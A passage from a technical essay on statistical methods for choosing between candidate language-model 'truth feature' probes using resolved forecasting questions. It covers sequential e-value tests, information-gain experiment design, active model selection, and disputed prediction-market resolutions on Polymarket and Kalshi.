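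Work on human forecasting also suggests that small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster always gives the true probability and another gives a noisy version of it. Even with 100 questions, the difference between them could fail to reach significance more than half the time. One reader replied that the simulated differences were small, since even the largest was about the same as the difference among the top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament.

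*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes on the order of 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky guessers. This agrees with the formula if the forecasters' probabilities differ widely. When the true chance is 0.7, 100 questions are enough to distinguish a forecaster who always says 0.7 from one whose probabilities are off by about 0.26. Two candidate features from the same model may differ by much less.

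### Choosing directly between two hypotheses

The team needs far fewer resolved questions if it assumes that one candidate is better by a known amount. Suppose the only possibilities are that own belief is right on 70% of the disagreements or on 30%. Each disagreement it gets right then favors the 70% rate by a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33, and each one it gets wrong favors the 30% rate by the same ratio.

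We can measure this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A ratio of 2.33 is 1.22 bits. If own belief is the better candidate, it gains 1.22 bits on 70% of the disagreements and loses 1.22 bits on the other 30%, for an average gain of 0.49 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 require 4.32 bits, so reaching them takes about 4.32 / 0.49, or roughly nine, disagreements on average. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves that dividing the required bits by the average gain gives approximately the average number of observations needed for a test that stops as soon as the odds reach a target.

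In practice, the team stops when one candidate leads by four disagreements, for example at 4–0 or 7–3, because a lead of three gives odds of only about 13 to 1. Reaching a lead of four takes 9.3 disagreements on average. At a disagreement rate of 5%, that is under 200 questions, compared with about 930 for the sign test.

Stopping early accounts for only part of the saving. If the team fixed the number of disagreements in advance and chose whichever candidate won the majority, 15 disagreements would give it a 95% chance of choosing correctly. The rest of the saving comes from assuming that the candidates can't be equally good or nearly so. The sign test needs 47 disagreements because it has to guard against that possibility.

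If the assumption is false, the method can badly mislead the team. It will eventually pick a winner even between two equally good candidates, after an average of 16 disagreements. If the better candidate is right in only 55% of disagreements, the team will choose the worse one 31% of the time, while believing the odds are at least 20 to 1 in its favor.

How strongly the final score of 35–15 favors own belief also depends on the assumptions. If 70% and 30% are the only possible rates, the odds in favor of own belief are about 23 million to 1. If we instead compare the hypothesis that the candidates are equally good with the hypothesis that own belief's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the likelihood ratio in favor of a difference is only about 10.

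The direct choice is reasonable when earlier tests on similar questions have shown a large gap between the two kinds of candidate, and the team only needs to find out which probe is which. For example, the team might have tested own-belief and human-belief candidates in an older version of the same model. The direct choice is unsafe if the model may know no more than people do about the subject, or if the search may have missed the own-belief candidate, because the two probes may then be about equally good. Mistaken resolutions also pull the rate toward 50%.

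### Questions that depend on one event

All of these calculations assume the outcomes are independent. Suppose ten of the disagreement questions each ask whether the river will flood a different town. A wet spring could settle most of them at once, and a candidate could be right on those questions because of one correct prediction about the weather.

If the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the team should divide the number of questions by:

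1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 10 with a within-group correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. If the 50 disagreements form five such groups, they provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the team needs about 130 disagreements instead of the 47 it would need if they were independent.

The reduction can be larger in real data. One reading-comprehension test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error of a model's score roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is equivalent to having about one-ninth as many questions. The standard error rose by a factor of 1.9 for a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, but by a factor of only 1.1 for another reading test.

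Large sets of outcomes may therefore contain less evidence than they seem to. Vivalt's 1,459 questions about economic trials came from only 36 papers, about 40 per paper. If results within a paper had a correlation of 0.2, the questions would provide about as much evidence as 160 independent ones.

The relevant correlation is between the candidates' score differences. When an event is equally unexpected under both candidates, both their errors rise, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect. This cancellation doesn't occur on questions where the candidates disagree, because exactly one of them is right.

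The team can handle groups by treating each event as the unit of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to paraphrases of the same question, estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions with all their paraphrases instead of sampling the paraphrases separately. The team could sample whole events in the same way, but it needs enough of them. With five events, a sign test that counts each event once can't reach the 5% level, because a fair coin gives five identical results 6.25% of the time. With six events, six identical results would be enough, because a fair coin gives them only about 3% of the time.

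Some dependence will remain even then. A recession can affect company failures, elections and commodity prices in the same year, so with questions from only one year, the team can't fully measure how its results would vary in other years.

### More than two candidates

Comparing more candidates makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. K candidates form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so three candidates have three pairs and eight have 28. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair showed a false difference in 19% of 2,000 runs.

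The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced that figure to 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models with about 7 billion parameters each on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three did after it. One of those three missed the cutoff under another, equally defensible method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

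For the running example, the limit is 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 with three candidates and 0.05 / 28 = 0.0018 with eight. The 35–15 split has a p-value of 0.0066, which is below the limit for three candidates but above the limit for eight.

The number of disagreements needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the better candidate in a pair is right on 70% of the disagreements, the formula gives 63 for three candidates and 95 for eight. For 1,024 candidates, a number Burns thought would still be manageable, it gives only about 230, even though there are more than 500,000 pairs.

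Every pair of candidates needs 47 disagreements, but some pairs rarely disagree. If own belief and the record candidate differ on 0.5% of questions, reaching 47 takes about 9,300 questions, even before the correction.

The team can report a model confidence set instead of a single winner. This is a group of candidates that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It is large when the evidence is weak and shrinks as outcomes come in. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version that remains valid however often the team updates it. A team with eight candidates might eliminate five within a few months and use the remaining questions to compare the other three.

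### Checking the score as outcomes arrive

Outcomes rarely arrive all at once, and the team will want to check the score every month. If it stops as soon as the difference looks significant, an ordinary test no longer limits false alarms to 5%, because each check gives one feature another chance to be ahead by luck. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated this with two equally good forecasters and 600 outcomes. The 5% test gave false alarms 12% of the time when they could also stop early, after 150, 300 or 450 outcomes. The rate reached 15% with more checks.

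Their alternative uses e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

In a betting version of the sign test, a bettor starts with $1 and stakes 40% of the current total on own belief at each disagreement. The total is multiplied by 1.4 if own belief is right and by 0.6 if it is wrong. If the candidates are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1, so the bettor expects no profit. In such a fair game, the probability that $1 ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every outcome and stop when it reaches $20, while keeping the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

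A second bettor can back human belief in the same way. Each bettor then needs $40 to keep the combined risk at 5%. After 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, the bettor backing own belief has about $61 (1.4³⁵ × 0.6¹⁵), which is enough.

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios 0.7 / 0.5 and 0.3 / 0.5. They compare a 70% rate with a 50% rate, so they allow for the possibility of no difference, which a direct choice between 70% and 30% leaves out. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that such a test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without a rule for accepting the hypothesis of no difference.

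If the "own belief" candidate is right 70% of the time, its bettor reaches $40 after about 45 disagreements on average. Unlucky runs take longer, so the team would have to plan for more than 60 disagreements to have an 80% chance of success. A test with a single check at the end would need 47, but the betting test can often stop much earlier. Henzi and Ziegel also compared rain forecasts for four European airports, where e-values and ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions. In some cases, a small part of the data was enough for strong evidence.

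They also give an e-value for probabilities. On a question to which human belief gives 0.6 and own belief gives 0.7, human belief has the better expected Brier score if the true chance is below 0.65. A bettor who thinks the true chance is 0.7 can place a bet that multiplies the total by 0.7 / 0.65 ≈ 1.08 if the event happens and by 0.3 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86 if it doesn't. If the bettor is right, reaching $40 takes about 655 such questions on average, close to the 660 needed for a test with a fixed number of questions.

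A large total shows only that one forecaster was better than the other at some point, though, because the hypothesis in Henzi and Ziegel's test is that the other is at least as good at every step. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. Evidence against the hypothesis could still accumulate. A probe that predicted floods well and everything else badly could win in the same way if the flood questions resolved first.

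Choe and Ramdas instead test which forecaster has been better on average so far. After each outcome, their method gives an interval for the average difference in scores. There is at most a 5% chance that any of these intervals misses the true average up to that time, however long the test runs. The method only requires the differences to have a fixed maximum size, as differences in Brier score do. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, especially when the differences vary a lot.

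One study compared two sources of probabilities for 25,165 American baseball games between 2010 and 2019. Betting odds had a better Brier score than the website FiveThirtyEight, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The confidence interval for the difference stayed on one side of zero only after about 10,000 games. In the study's analysis of rain forecasts for Brussels, one method was clearly ahead by 2012, but its lead was uncertain again from late that year until late 2015. A team that stopped at the first significant result would have missed this change, which is a reason to keep scoring the remaining questions after choosing a candidate.

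These methods work best when each outcome arrives before the next prediction. In the running example, however, the team records all 1,000 predictions on the same day. If the questions are independent and the team scores each one at its deadline, it can still multiply the results in order of deadline. If several questions depend on one event, it should place one bet on the whole group. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) similarly bets on independent episodes instead of single questions when it tests how well models understand price charts. Forecasts whose waiting periods overlap are harder to handle. Henzi and Ziegel split them into separate sequences and average the results, which reduces statistical power, and Choe and Ramdas describe finding a more powerful method as an open problem.

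Sequential tests can also correct for several comparisons. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compares a larger and a smaller version of an old language model on ten categories of sentence-completion questions. It uses the first 161 questions from each category, in random order, and controls the risk of making any false claim across the ten categories. A team could similarly divide its questions by subject to find out where the own-belief candidate is better.

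### Error bars in published evaluations

Miller observed in 2024 that evaluations of language models usually report the highest score in bold with no error bar. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, makes the same criticism and notes that every method it implements is decades old. When researchers do report standard errors, the errors are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that those from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error that is 40% too small makes a set of questions look 2.8 times as large as it is, the same factor as in the flood example, and one that is 60% too small makes it look more than six times as large.

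Miller's planning example gives a number close to the one for the sign test. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, he calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 independent questions, and he recommends that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Many tests are smaller. *DRBENCHER* (2026) uses McNemar's test on 268 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% correctly and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that could easily have been luck (p = 0.243). The gap between Opus and GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was large enough to be clear.

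A fixed probe gives the same probability every time it runs on the same prompt, so the team doesn't have to average repeated answers. The models in these evaluations write their answers and may answer the same question differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, this accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the scores.

The Ukrainian grammar study publishes the raw scores of all 19 models on every item, so other researchers can repeat the tests or apply stricter ones. A team that compares candidate features can likewise publish, for every question, each candidate's probability, the outcome and the event the question belongs to. Readers who suspect that the team has counted ten questions about one event, such as a wet spring, as ten separate successes can then regroup the questions and recalculate the result.

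## Choosing which costly tests to run

Forecasting questions cost almost nothing, but a furnace test that occupies a laboratory for six weeks can cost as much as hundreds of them. A team that needs results on dozens of questions where the candidates disagree may have to choose which ones to pay to settle. Because it has already recorded each candidate's probability for every question, it can calculate in advance how much each outcome is likely to help identify the right candidate.

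### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty on average. The measure builds on Claude Shannon's work on entropy. If something has probability p of being true, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain.

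Suppose the team thinks own belief and human belief are equally likely to be the candidate with the right probabilities, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. On one question, own belief gives "yes" a probability of a and human belief gives it b. The team could apply Bayes' theorem to each possible answer, work out the uncertainty that would remain, and average the two. A shorter method starts from the uncertainty about the answer. Before the team knows which candidate is right, "yes" has a probability of (a + b)/2, so this uncertainty is H((a + b)/2). If the team knew which candidate was right, it would be H(a) or H(b), or (H(a) + H(b))/2 on average. The difference is the expected information gain:

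gain = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2

Strictly, this is how much knowing the right candidate would reveal about the answer. Knowing the answer would reveal the same amount about the right candidate, because both amounts equal the entropy of the answer plus the entropy of the candidate, minus their joint entropy.

If the two candidates give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, because either answer moves the odds between the candidates from even to 9 to 1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. With 0.9 and 0.5, the gain is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits. With 0.55 and 0.45, it is only 0.007 bits, even though the probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.5. If both candidates give 0.5, the gain is zero, even though the answer is as uncertain as it can be.

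The expected information gain from a test falls as the team becomes more confident in one candidate. Suppose a "yes" answer to a question has a probability of 0.9 under the own-belief candidate and 0.1 under the other. The question is expected to yield about 0.53 bits if the two candidates are equally likely, but only about 0.12 bits if the team already gives own belief a probability of 95%.

The team can use the same formula to design an experiment. In the earlier alloy example, own belief gave a probability of 0.85 that the alloy would survive at 700 °C and human belief gave 0.30, for a gain of 0.24 bits. The team can run the probes for other temperatures with very little compute. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.80 at 600 °C, the gain is 0.06 bits, and if they are 0.40 and 0.10 at 800 °C, it is 0.09 bits. The laboratory should then run the test at 700 °C, where the gain is largest.

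### Price and delay

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that people usually choose experiments by their information alone, "setting aside experimental costs". The simplest way to include costs is to divide the information gained by the cost. An experiment that costs 200 units and gains 0.53 bits gives 0.0027 bits per unit. A question that costs 5 units and gains 0.15 bits gives 0.029 bits per unit, about 11 times as much.

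However, the team can't add up the gains from separate questions, because each answer reduces the uncertainty that the next one can remove. The sum for the 40 questions it could ask with 200 units would be 6 bits, but there is only 1 bit to gain. If the questions are independent and the candidates always give 0.9 and 0.5, five questions together yield about 0.53 bits, so with 25 units the team can get the same expected information as from the experiment.

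The experiment may still be worth its price if there are few cheap questions. Three of them provide only 0.37 bits of information, and if there are no more, the team has to pay for the experiment to learn anything further. Cheap questions also provide less information when their results are correlated. If all 40 questions depend on one wet spring and their results have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two independent questions and provide roughly 0.27 bits.

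To account for delay, the team can assign a cost of w units to each week of waiting. Suppose the five questions take 52 weeks to resolve and the experiment takes 6 weeks. The questions then cost 25 + 52w units in total, because the team waits for all five at once, and the experiment costs 200 + 6w. The experiment costs less when w is more than about 3.8. A team that must choose a probe by a fixed date can instead ignore any test that would finish later.

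Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. The team has to decide which probe to use, so an extra bit of information is useful only if it could change that choice. If two candidates give nearly the same answers on the questions that matter to the team, it shouldn't spend much time or money finding out which one is right.

### Older rules for telling rival models apart

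Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, applied this idea to scientific problems where theory suggests several possible mechanisms. Under their rule, a scientist runs an experiment, updates the probability of each model and then chooses the next experiment. The exact gain was difficult to calculate, so they maximized an upper bound on it. For a yes-or-no question and two models with current probabilities p₁ and p₂, the bound is:

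p₁p₂ (a − b) log₂[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, thought it strange to maximize an upper bound on the gain, since the true gain may be much smaller. They also warned that the rule can favor experiments that reveal a lot about models that earlier data have almost ruled out.

Herman Chernoff's rule treats the leading hypothesis as true and chooses the experiments that best separate it from its rivals. The experimenter stops when the leader is 1/c times as likely as the best alternative, where c is the cost of an observation divided by the approximate cost of a wrong choice. If a question costs 5 units and choosing the wrong probe would cost 500, the team would stop at odds of 100 to 1.

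In one of their simulations, a single coin in a set landed heads 45% of the time and the others were fair. The experimenter knew these numbers and had to find the odd coin. Under both rules, the experimenter tossed whichever coin seemed most likely to be the odd one. With 3 coins, this took 1,518 tosses on average, compared with 2,695 when the experimenter picked coins at random. With 12 coins, it took 6,060 tosses instead of 24,206. Choosing tests well saved more tosses when there were more coins, which suggests that it would help a team with eight candidate features more than a team with two.

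Chernoff's rule is efficient in theory when each observation requires very few resources and the experimenter can make many of them. In small samples, the hypothesis that looks best early on is often wrong. In another simulation with three coins, Chernoff's rule needed 201 tosses on average and Box and Hill's needed 140, although in theory Chernoff's should have needed fewer.

In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov introduced another criterion, T-optimality, for models with adjustable parameters. The experimenter assumes that one model is true, with specific parameter values, and chooses measurements that the rival model can't fit well even with its best parameters. According to *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012), one of their examples compared a constant with a quadratic curve. Suppose the true curve is y = x² for x between −1 and 1. If the experimenter measures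 only at −1 and 1, every result is 1 and a constant of 1 fits perfectly. If the experimenter moves half the measurements to 0, the best constant is 0.5, which misses every result by 0.5.

Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, object to methods that require the experimenter to assume which model is true, since the experiment is meant to find that out. Their alternative treats the two models equally and chooses measurements that keep the models' predictions as far apart as possible, even when each model's parameters can vary within a region around their expected values.

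This objection matters less for fixed probes, which have no parameters left to adjust. T-optimality then amounts to choosing the questions with the largest squared difference, (a − b)², which is the same whichever candidate is true. This difference is also how much lower the right candidate's expected squared error is than the other's.

The table compares the three measures for two equally likely candidates.

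| Probabilities of "yes" | Expected gain (bits) | Box and Hill's bound (bits) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.89 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the bound exceeds the 1 bit available, but the order of the questions is still correct. The squared difference is the same for the last two rows, although the expected gain is five times higher for 0.99 and 0.89. The extra gain comes from the rare "no", which is 11 times as likely under one candidate as under the other. It depends on the 0.99 being accurate, and few probes are that well calibrated, so it may be safer to cap probabilities at, say, 0.95 when choosing questions.

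### Modern computation

A spreadsheet can calculate the expected gain when the questions are yes-or-no and there are only a few candidates. The calculation is harder when the outcome is a quantity, such as how many hours an alloy lasts before it fails, or when an experiment has many settings. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for these cases.

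The basic method simulates many possible outcomes, then runs a second set of simulations for each one to estimate its overall probability. Halving the error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation. Newer methods avoid most of this extra computation. Some learn a single approximation that covers all the outcomes while also improving the experiment's settings. Free software for Bayesian experimental design includes the open-source toolkit *TestBED* (2026).

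### Choosing among trained models with few labels

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when they must choose among many trained models but can't afford to label every example in a large dataset. In active model selection, they label only the examples most likely to show which model is best.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method for choosing the best of several models that sort examples into categories. CODA combines all the models' predictions into a provisional label for each example and uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one category with another. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that each model is the best. It then selects the example whose true label would most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels that example, and CODA updates its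 estimates.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. More than half the time, it found a model within 1% of the best one's accuracy after fewer than 25 labels. More than 80% of the time, it needed fewer than 100. They also added up how far the chosen model fell short of the best one over the first 100 labels, and by this measure CODA beat the five other methods on 18 of the 26 tasks.

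CODA did worse than random selection on four tasks. Its worst result was on CoLA, a language task, where its total shortfall was about six times that of random selection. CODA had assumed the two categories were more balanced than they were, and after about 70 labels it chose a model that always gave the same answer. A team whose questions mostly resolve as "no" could make a similar mistake and choose a probe that simply leans toward "no".

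The provisional labels are a more serious problem for choosing between truth features. They helped CODA considerably in the first steps, but they favor models that agree with the majority. If five of a team's eight candidates follow human opinion in slightly different ways, the provisional labels will mostly match human opinion, and the own-belief candidate will start at a disadvantage. The team should instead give all its candidates the same starting probability, even if it then needs more outcomes.

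Select-LLM, introduced in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025), starts by treating each language model as equally likely to be the best. It compares the models' written answers and picks questions on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers. In tests on 23 datasets with 156 models, it needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative on every dataset, by up to 81.8%.

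### Choosing tests in batches

In both studies, the researchers could use each label to choose the next question. A team that waits a year for each outcome would need ten years to test ten questions this way, so it has to choose many at once.

Picking the questions with the highest individual gains can produce a poor batch. Suppose two candidate features assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a flood in each of two neighboring towns, and the towns always flood together. A question about either town is worth 0.53 bits alone, but the second question adds nothing to the first. An independent question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would add about 0.055 bits, so it is the better second choice. The team should build the batch one question at a time, adding whichever contributes the most beyond those already chosen.

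The team can estimate the gain from a batch of independent questions by simulation. It picks a candidate at random, draws answers using that candidate's probabilities, updates the odds and records how much uncertainty remains. Averaging over a few thousand repetitions gives a good estimate. For related questions, the team would also need to know how likely their answers are to coincide, which the candidates' separate probabilities don't show. Using only one question per event avoids most of this problem.

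Rainforth and colleagues note that choosing tests step by step is usually more effective than fixing them all in advance, because each choice can use the earlier results. But picking the best next test every time isn't quite optimal, since a less informative test now may make later tests more useful. Madani (2012), in *Active Model Selection*, showed that finding the best plan is NP-hard even in a simplified version of the problem, with a fixed budget of tests for finding the most accurate model. This means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Some recent systems use a neural network, trained beforehand on simulated experiments, to choose each test based on the results so far. In published comparisons, these systems have done better than picking the best next test each time.

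With only two candidates, the team loses little by choosing questions in batches. Under Box and Hill's rule, the current odds scale the value of every question equally, so they don't affect which question is best. With eight candidates, early outcomes may eliminate five, and the best remaining questions are then the ones that separate the other three.

A team can combine the two approaches by starting all the cheap questions that are slow to resolve on the first day, then running short experiments while it waits. If the experiments are six-week furnace tests, the team can run about eight rounds in a year and use all the outcomes known so far to choose each round. If the cheap questions are enough to decide between the candidate features early, the team can cancel the remaining experiments.

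### When every candidate is wrong

Calculating the expected gain requires assuming that one of the candidates gives the right probabilities. Rainforth and colleagues warn that this kind of design is especially sensitive to a false assumption, because the experimenter uses the model both to choose the data and to interpret them. For example, if someone assumes that a relationship is a straight line, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, and those measurements can't reveal a curve in the middle.

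A large difference between two candidate truth features may come from an oddity in one probe. Suppose a probe gives extreme probabilities whenever a statement contains an unfamiliar company name, and this affects 10 of 1,000 questions. Those 10 questions will be near the top of a list ranked by expected gain. If the team pays for only 20 outcomes, half of its test may measure how the probe reacts to unfamiliar names.

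The result can also look much more certain than it is. Suppose own belief gives a probability of 0.9 and human belief gives 0.1 on each of four independent questions, but the true probability is 0.5. Each outcome then multiplies the odds by 9 in favor of one candidate or the other. After four outcomes, there is a 62.5% chance that the odds favor one candidate by at least 81 to 1, even though neither helps predict the answers to these questions.

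A dummy candidate that always gives 0.5 shows the problem. If three of the four answers are "yes", own belief beats human belief by 81 to 1 but beats the dummy by only 1.17 to 1. When the usual frequency of "yes" answers is far from 50%, a dummy that gives that frequency is better.

The team can also choose tests that would still be informative if the statistical model it uses to predict their results were somewhat wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a game against an opponent who can distort that model's predictions by a limited amount, and looks for the experiment with the best worst-case result. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that some wrong parameter values describe the data better than others, so a test can still be useful when no candidate is exactly right. The choice may then be between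 two flawed probes, and which one is better can depend on the questions the team selected.

### Reweighting the selected questions

Candidates are better on some kinds of question than on others, so the questions the team selects can favor the wrong candidate. The selection wouldn't matter if one candidate gave exactly the right probability on every question and the team chose the questions without knowing their outcomes.

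Suppose two candidates differ widely on 100 questions and slightly on the other 900. The team resolves a random 50 of the first group and a random 45 of the second. In the first group, own belief's squared error is lower by 0.10 on average. In the second, it is higher by 0.02. Over the 95 resolved questions, own belief leads by an average of 0.043. But each question from the first group represents 2 questions in the full set, and each from the second represents 20. With these weights, the average is:

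(50 × 2 × 0.10 − 45 × 20 × 0.02) / 1,000 = −0.008

Human belief is therefore slightly better over the full set, although own belief won the unweighted comparison.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyzed the same problem for models that researchers fit to selected data. They proved an upper limit on the fitted model's error that grows with the largest ratio of a kind of case's frequency in use to its frequency in the selected data. If floods make up 20% of the questions a team cares about and 2% of its test, the ratio for floods is 10. Errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose the true value is 0.6, the best available model gives 0.5, and the fitted model gives 0.4 because of the data selected. Each step adds an error of 0.1, but the total squared error is 0.04, twice the sum of the separate squared errors. In their experiments, a rule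 for selecting data that also considered representativeness and this interaction worked better than one that considered only information.

Weighting works only if every question had a known chance of selection above zero. If the team always takes the questions with the highest gain, the others have no chance of selection, and weights can't correct for that. The team should instead select at random, giving informative questions a higher chance and every question at least a small one.

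The weights also make the result less precise. Dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares gives a rough estimate of how many equally weighted questions would provide the same amount of evidence. For the 95 questions above, this is 1,000² / 18,200, or about 55. Kay and colleagues note that weighted estimates are especially unreliable early on, when there are few labels. The two methods they compared that used such weights were each the best on only one of the 26 tasks.

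A team with many candidates can use unweighted results from highly informative questions to shorten the list, and then compare the remaining candidates on a weighted random sample. The sample should come from questions that were not used to shorten the list.

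## Ruling on how a question resolved

After a flood, an election or a furnace test, someone has to decide whether the team's question resolved yes or no. This usually takes a few minutes, but sometimes the answer depends on an undefined word, a source that has closed or a fact that came out a day late. A mistaken ruling counts against the candidate feature that was right.

### Who decides

Metaculus compares a question's written resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the text wherever they reasonably can. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled, and the last two don't count toward anyone's score. A question is Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict, and Annulled if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them.

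If the source named in a question has closed or become inadequate, Metaculus administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the question rules this out. They can also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong. To limit the work, Metaculus rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

The prediction market Kalshi also settles disputes itself, while Polymarket leaves them to an outside service called UMA. A user proposes an answer and posts a bond, which was about $750 in a case the crypto firm Galaxy (2026) describes. The answer stands unless another user posts the same amount to challenge it. After a second challenge, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens have more votes.

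UMA penalizes voters in the minority, which it says pushes voters toward the correct answer. But a voter avoids the penalty by predicting what the other voters will choose, whether or not it is correct. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputes. In nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had bet on the answer. A spokesman for UMA's foundation said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

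One voter who bets on the disputes he helps to settle told the Journal that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. A team can get careful rulings without that conflict of interest by paying adjudicators for their time.

Polymarket may come to rely less on UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket tentatively plans to move new markets on November 2, 2026, to a system that can also use other data sources to resolve them.

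### Three disputed rulings

In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In June, he attended a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, 404 Media reported. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved as "yes" on July 1, and someone disputed the resolution.

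Several news outlets had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit, but Polymarket then announced that "a consensus of credible reporting" had not confirmed it, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that 93.25% of the votes went to "no suit" and that the market closed as "no" on July 8, with a total volume of $242 million.

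The word "suit" had no agreed definition, and asking for a consensus of reporters didn't produce one. UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A record candidate that reflected this precedent could have predicted the answer without representing anything about tailoring. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace.

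A 2026 dispute arose even though the wording was clear. Polymarket users were betting on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by the end of May 31. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes the rule that any sale by the deadline would resolve the market as "yes". Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and 31 but did not disclose the sale until June 1. The price of a "yes" share rose to 81 cents.

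The rule set a deadline for the sale but not for the evidence of it. Polymarket then added a note: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell below one cent. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) explains that the voters had to decide whether the date of the sale or the date of its announcement counted, or declare the question too early to settle. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reported that they upheld "no".

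If a candidate had given the sale a probability of 0.9, a team that copied Polymarket's answer would record a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

Kalshi's users bet on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before March 1, 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28. Kalshi invoked a "death carveout", a clause under which death didn't count as leaving office, and traders sued the company for $54 million, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* (2026). Kalshi's chief executive said the clause keeps the rules simple.

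Here the headline question and the detailed rules led to different answers. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that it is very hard to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline. Probes score the statement in the prompt, so if the prompt contains only "Khamenei will leave office before March 1", Kalshi's ruling depends on a condition that no candidate had as input.

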